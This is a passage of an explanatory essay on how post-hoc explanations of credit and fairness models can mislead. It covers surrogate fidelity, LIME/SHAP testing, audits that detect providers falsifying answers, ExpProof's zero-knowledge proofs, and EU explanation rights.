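The paper describes this as detection with a 100% success rate, but the researchers built the competing explanations by hand and knew which one was right. An auditor with a single explanation that scored 0.74 would not know whether that was low for the dataset. She could get around this by writing an explanation that names only race and comparing the two scores. The black boxes were also unusually easy to expose because each relied on one feature, whereas a bank's model might use race a little, alongside twenty other features.

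AXE also shares fidelity's trouble with proxies. When every explanation names the same single feature, as in these tests, the AXE score is the fidelity of a nearest-neighbour model built on that feature. In the town where postcode and group always coincide, the people most like an applicant by postcode are also the most like her by group, so an explanation that names postcode gets the same score as one that names group. The foils in the experiment scored well below race and gender, so they can't have been good proxies, and the tests don't show how AXE would perform with one that was.

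Popoola and Sheppard argue that whether a model reasons the same way about different groups depends on what would happen if someone changed a person's group, and that data from existing cases can't settle this without assumptions about cause and effect. They also say that explanations built after the fact are structurally incapable of certifying fair reasoning. The postcode example supports their argument when the auditor can only observe the black box, but it doesn't show that she would fail if she could run it on her own cases.

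### Changing the inputs

Spieker and colleagues tested explanations by changing inputs. Their method, metamorphic testing, comes from software engineering, where testers often don't know the right output for an input but may know how the output should change when the input does. If income ranks first in an explanation, changing income should move the prediction more than changing a feature at the bottom of the ranking.

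They trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, then kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine-quality models with an error within 15% of the best. The finding described above about supposedly irrelevant features came from one of five checks. The shares of cases that failed the other four are given below.

| What should happen | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
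|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top features each respond more to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

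LIME and SHAP were fairly good at distinguishing the most important feature from the least important. They were poor at measuring how much more one feature mattered than another, so an applicant has little reason to conclude that a feature with twice the score of the next matters twice as much.

The check on models with different top features matters most for rationalization. A reader who sees two equally accurate models with different main reasons would assume that they work differently. In most such cases the models' behaviour did not support that assumption, and Spieker and colleagues suspect that the explanation method often created the difference. If so, an explainer who picks a model for its pleasant explanation may end up with a story that isn't true even of that model. Different top features were rare, though, appearing in 10% to 12% of comparisons with SHAP and at most 3% with LIME.

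LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly all the wine models. That may be because the feature dominates, or because LIME hides real differences between the models, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

The failure rates in this study describe honest explanations, since nobody was trying to deceive anyone. An auditor who ran the checks on a bank's explanation and saw half of them fail would therefore learn little about the bank's honesty. The study is also small, with 50 test cases per dataset. Both datasets concern things rather than people, and the researchers chose the size of each change after preliminary trials.

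A targeted change can be far more informative than a general failure rate. An auditor can show that the postcode list is wrong with a single query, by changing only the postcode of the refused woman in group B and running the black box again. The auditor needs live access to the black box and has to trust that the bank hasn't rigged it to recognise test cases.

The auditor can avoid both conditions if the proxy is imperfect. In the version of the town where 5% of each group lives in the other district, about 50 of every 10,000 real applicants already show that the reason is false, and she only has to look them up.

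## What must be shown besides fidelity?

An audience that knows only a surrogate's fidelity has to trust the explainer about everything else. Whether that trust is sensible depends on what the explainer stands to gain.

### Shared and opposing interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where the explainer and the audience want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. Engineers who debug their own model gain nothing by fooling themselves, and a company that builds a skin-cancer tool wants the doctors who use it to understand it. These settings are cooperative. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial setting. The applicant may use the bank's explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest.

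The argument that explanations made after the fact can't serve the law's purposes in adversarial settings has five steps:

1. Lawmakers want explanations to give people grounds for trust and to help them act, by contesting a decision or doing better next time.
2. A false explanation achieves neither.
3. People who deal with each other for years have a reason to be truthful, because a liar loses trust. A refused applicant may get one explanation and never hear from the bank again.
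4. The bank can choose among many plausible explanations, and no agreed standard identifies the correct one.
5. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to run the model. But then she can test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations of single decisions are either trivial or harmful in adversarial settings. They still recommend the explanations for debugging and scientific discovery.

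The fifth step is convincing for a regulator who wants to know about discrimination. It is weaker for an applicant, who can't run the model, because a table of approval rates doesn't show which of her own circumstances counted against her.

The best reply is to concede that nobody should trust an explainer with a free choice, and to take that choice away. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, quote Bordt and colleagues' verdict with approval, then design a system that binds the bank to one model and one explanation method. They add that a single customer can't check explanations for consistency, because that takes many explained decisions and she has only her own. The reply depends on the available safeguards, and each covers only some failures.

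### Publishing more than fidelity

The simplest safeguard is to report the black box's own parity gap beside the surrogate's. This exposes any hidden gap, however the surrogate's mistakes are distributed, but it doesn't show whether the surrogate gives false reasons for the black box's decisions.

Reporting fidelity separately for each group is weaker. The table compares three surrogates from earlier examples. The "balanced" one refuses 800 majority applicants whom the black box approved and approves 200 minority applicants whom the black box refused. For the postcode list, the groups are A and B instead of majority and minority.

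| | Flattering surrogate | Balanced surrogate | Postcode list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, majority | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Fidelity, minority | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap in the surrogate | 0 | 0 | same as the black box |
| Gap in the black box | 0.20 | 0.20 | same as the surrogate |

Fidelity by group exposes only the flattering surrogate. But a minority applicant learns from it that the list is wrong about one in five people in her group, which the two gaps don't show.

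The bank could also report the range of gaps across all surrogates that agree with the black box about equally well, to show how much the gap depends on which surrogate it chose. A regulator who sees one rule with no gap may be reassured, but not if she learns that other rules in this group show gaps of up to 0.4. Once she knows the black box's true gap, though, the range adds little on that point.

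A range is more useful for reasons, because they can't be determined from the decisions alone. If half of the good surrogates use missed payments and half don't, the bank shouldn't claim that missed payments were the reason for its decision. But even if the surrogates agree, they may not give the real reason. If the bank in the postcode town considers only surrogates that leave out group, the accurate ones may all rely on postcode, which would be the wrong reason.

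### Fixing the choice in advance

Suppose 5% of an explanation program's runs produce a flattering list by chance. A bank that runs the program 50 times and keeps the result it likes best has a 92% chance of getting such a list. Fixing the procedure in advance prevents the bank from making these extra attempts.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recommends that explainers publish all their settings, including the random seeds and the computing budget, with the budget counted in steps rather than time because faster computers do more in a minute. Where randomness is unavoidable, it also recommends declaring a set of seeds beforehand or combining the results from many seeds.

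An auditor who reruns a bank's declared procedure and gets the same explanation has confirmed only that the procedure can produce it. The bank may have tried a hundred other procedures first. Because it holds the model, it can test procedures in private and then "pre-commit" to one that gives the explanation it prefers. The paper therefore proposes that regulators develop common specifications for each field. In banking, these would cover the kinds of model, the explanation methods and the rule for ranking explanations.

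A procedure can mislead even when it is fixed honestly in advance. For the ten loan applicants, a standing instruction to report the best single-threshold rule leaves two candidates, and both halve the gap. A common standard also lets a dishonest bank know which method everybody has to use and rig its model against that method.

### Letting the auditor do the work

If the auditor fits the surrogate herself, the bank can't choose it. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the bank's explanations and run their own tests. These tests may resemble explanation methods, but what matters is who designs them. The auditor needs to know which inputs the model takes and be able to run it on cases of her choice. Customers can attempt a smaller version of this audit by pooling the decisions they received.

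Her surrogate may still be too crude to show the full gap, and her tools may still give misleading results on a rigged model. She may also prefer a particular result. For example, a campaign group looking for discrimination could search the same set of surrogates as the bank and publish the one with the largest gap. She should therefore fix her procedure in advance too.

With the bank's source code and training data, she could retrain the model and try other settings, but she would still have little basis for objecting to a design that works well on the bank's data. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that many examiners have the staff to retrace the work of a large development team.

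An auditor can detect false reasons by changing the inputs. In the postcode town, changing only the postcode of the refused woman from group B shows whether a bank really uses postcodes. But a bank that does use them would pass a test that changed only her group, even though its rule disadvantages group B as much as a rule based on group would. The auditor still needs the parity gap to detect that disadvantage.

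Changing one input at a time can also miss a reason. A bank might require an income of 30,000 from anyone who belongs to group B or lives in the south. The woman earns 25,000, belongs to group B and lives in the south, so this bank still refuses her if the auditor changes only her group or only her postcode. Changing both at once shows that they matter.

### Are these the deployed model's answers?

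Every safeguard so far assumes that the bank gives the auditor the same answers it gives its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta reportedly tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. As a result, the library looked cleaner to the regulators than a general search for scams would have shown.

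A few false answers can change an audit's result. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, two false answers can make the parity gap look 0.01 smaller.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes using prior knowledge of the task to catch false answers. The auditor collects cases whose true outcomes she knows, such as borrowers who did or didn't repay, and asks the bank for its predictions. She tolerates errors up to a limit because no model is perfect. If the bank has changed its answers to look fair, they will often be less accurate, and the errors may exceed her limit.

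She has to keep her data secret, because if the bank knows the data and the limit, it can look for answers that are both fair and accurate enough. Under the paper's assumptions, such answers always exist.

The paper calculates her chance of success by treating each set of answers as a point in space. Let τ be the greatest distance from the true outcomes that she tolerates, δ the distance from those outcomes to the nearest answers with no gap, and n the number of queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the bank's honest answers are equally likely to lie anywhere within τ, and that the bank makes the smallest change that removes its gap. The chance of detection is then

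$$P(\text{detected})=1-\frac{\cos\varphi\,\sin^{n-1}\varphi+\int_0^{\varphi}\sin^n t\,dt}{\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^n t\,dt},\qquad\text{where }\cos\varphi=\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

The published version subtracts the cosine term from the integral in the numerator, but the geometry requires adding it. If the true outcomes have no gap, δ is 0 and she has no chance of catching the bank, while if δ equals τ, she is certain to catch it. When δ is a tenth of τ, her chance is 20% with 100 queries and 98% with 1,000.

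The 98% depends heavily on the assumption about honest answers. With many queries, almost all the points within τ lie close to the limit, so the imagined bank is nearly always one of the least accurate she would accept. A bank with a more accurate model could lie more without exceeding the limit.

The experiments support this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used up to 5,000 queries to measure how much of a gap a platform could hide before its errors exceeded the limit. When the task was to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, the hidden gap fell to zero as the number of queries grew. In the other three cases they plotted, one with photographs and two with census data on employment, the platform could always hide some of the gap. An auditor can set a strict limit for smiles because they are easy to recognise. This is harder to do for loans, because repayment is harder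 to predict and nobody knows whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

Known decisions leave the bank less room than known outcomes. Godinot and colleagues, in a paper from August 2026, let the auditor include k people whose real decisions she has already learned, for example from customers who showed her the bank's letter. One false answer about any of them exposes the bank. If the bank falsifies m of n answers, and q is the chance that it fails to recognise a test case, then

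$$P(\text{detected})=1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

In the loan example, the bank can hide its whole gap by giving 400 false answers among 10,000, all about the minority. If the bank can't recognise the test cases, testing ten customers chosen at random catches it 34% of the time, and testing ten minority customers catches it 89% of the time. A bank that expected the test to focus on the minority could instead falsify 1,600 answers about the majority. Testing ten known customers from each group would catch either version about 89% of the time.

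Godinot and colleagues also hide which cases the auditor checks. The bank has to label a large set of candidates and commit to its answers. The auditor then picks a random sample and looks up the answers with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the bank from learning which entries she reads, so the bank can no longer falsify only the audited cases.

In their calculations, this roughly doubles the chance of detection. With 50 known answers, that chance rises from 68% to 90% for race in COMPAS and from 20% to 36% for gender in the Taiwanese credit-card data. In a collection of social media posts where the smallest language group makes up 8% of the candidates, it rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

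However, the comparison favours the new protocol. In the ordinary audit, the bank hides half of its gap. In the hidden audit, it gives as many false answers in all seven tests as a bank hiding the whole gap would, because the formula includes a safety margin larger than the gap the auditor permits. A real bank could take more risk. For race in COMPAS, a standard estimate of sampling error suggests that it could give about 94 false answers instead of 156 and still pass the fairness test four times out of five. An auditor with fifty known answers would then catch it about 75% of the time, better than 68% but well short of 90%.

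Both methods check the answers an auditor uses to calculate gaps and fidelity, but neither tests the reasons a surrogate gives. They also cover only the time of the audit, since a bank can change its model the next day. Even an honest update may mean that an old decision no longer matches the current model, so the auditor should use recent decisions.

### Proving that the explanation was computed correctly

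ExpProof, the system by Yadav and colleagues, lets an applicant check that her explanation came from the bank's committed model, although the model stays secret. It works with LIME:

1. The bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This works like a sealed envelope, because outsiders can't read the contents and the bank can't replace them. The settings for LIME are either public or sealed in the same way.
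2. The applicant sends her data and a random number.
3. The bank combines her number with one that it committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate LIME's variations of her case. Neither side can choose the variations.
4. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation was correct without revealing the model.
5. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

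Generating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. Checking is fast partly because the proof doesn't repeat every calculation. For example, it shows only that no other weights would fit much better than LIME's, without repeating the search for the best ones. The neural networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units, so a large model could require much more computation.

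The proof prevents the bank from swapping models between customers, rerunning LIME until it likes the result, or altering the output. It doesn't show that LIME was a good choice or that the bank chose sensible settings. If the bank commits to a neighbourhood width at which LIME gives race almost no weight, every explanation will leave race out even though the proofs are valid. Yadav and colleagues also say that their system can't stop a bank from training a biased model to produce explanations that look innocent.

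The same limit would apply to proofs about rule lists. A bank could prove that the flattering surrogate has 96% fidelity, because it does.

### Deciding with a readable model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop CORELS, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She reasoned that a surrogate that matched the black box in every respect would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other surrogate must be wrong somewhere.

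Researchers disagree about how much accuracy we lose by using a readable model instead of a black box. Rudin argues that on tabular data with meaningful features, readable models often do as well as complicated ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting reoffending, produced by the CORELS algorithm, which is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts. Others expect a real loss of accuracy, and some of them, such as Babic and Cohen, would accept it.

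Bordt and colleagues report relevant accuracy figures in an appendix, although they weren't trying to settle this question. On German Credit, logistic regression was 74% accurate and a model made of many trees 76%. On the diabetes data, linear regression reached 71% and a random forest 74%. The differences are small, but two percentage points would mean 200 more mistakes among 10,000 loan applicants. A regression with 20 features is also harder to read than five lines, and a shorter model might lose more accuracy. Images and raw text are a harder case for Rudin's proposal, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader.

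A readable model removes the false surrogate, but the bank can still deceive by picking the most presentable of several accurate models, relying on a proxy, or publishing one model and using another. The auditor would still need known answers to detect a switched model. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. They also say that if society won't give a company any discretion over its explanations, the only solution is to forbid the black box.

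### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. When Bordt and colleagues wrote, it was unclear how far this right extended. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered much of that question in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how the check worked.

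The CJEU held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The description must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula isn't enough. The company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs her right of access against the company's interest in secrecy.

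The judgment doesn't mention surrogates, but the words "actually applied" count against the postcode list. The bank applied a rule based on group but described one based on postcodes. It also misled the applicant about which of her data it had used, and its answer to "what if I lived in the north?" is false. On this reading, the bank could not defend the list by showing that it had perfect fidelity.

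A surrogate that hides a parity gap is harder to exclude. The GDPR right belongs to one person and concerns her own data. If the list names the correct features and correctly explains why she was refused, she may have received what the Court requires, even if the same list misrepresents how the bank treats her group. Because the bank is allowed to simplify, it also has some choice about what to leave out.

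Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that was not in the draft Bordt and colleagues examined. A person has this right when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring systems, to make a decision that seriously affects her, and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right depends on automated decision-making. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

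Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties but depends on the same definition of high risk, so it is uncertain whether people can use it before December 2027.

An explanation that conceals the use of race would fail Article 86 if race was a main element of the decision. But the article sets no test of accuracy and doesn't require separate figures for each group. It also places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought the model and may pass on the seller's surrogate in good faith. The applicant would then have to show that the explanation is false, and Article 86 doesn't give her access to the model.
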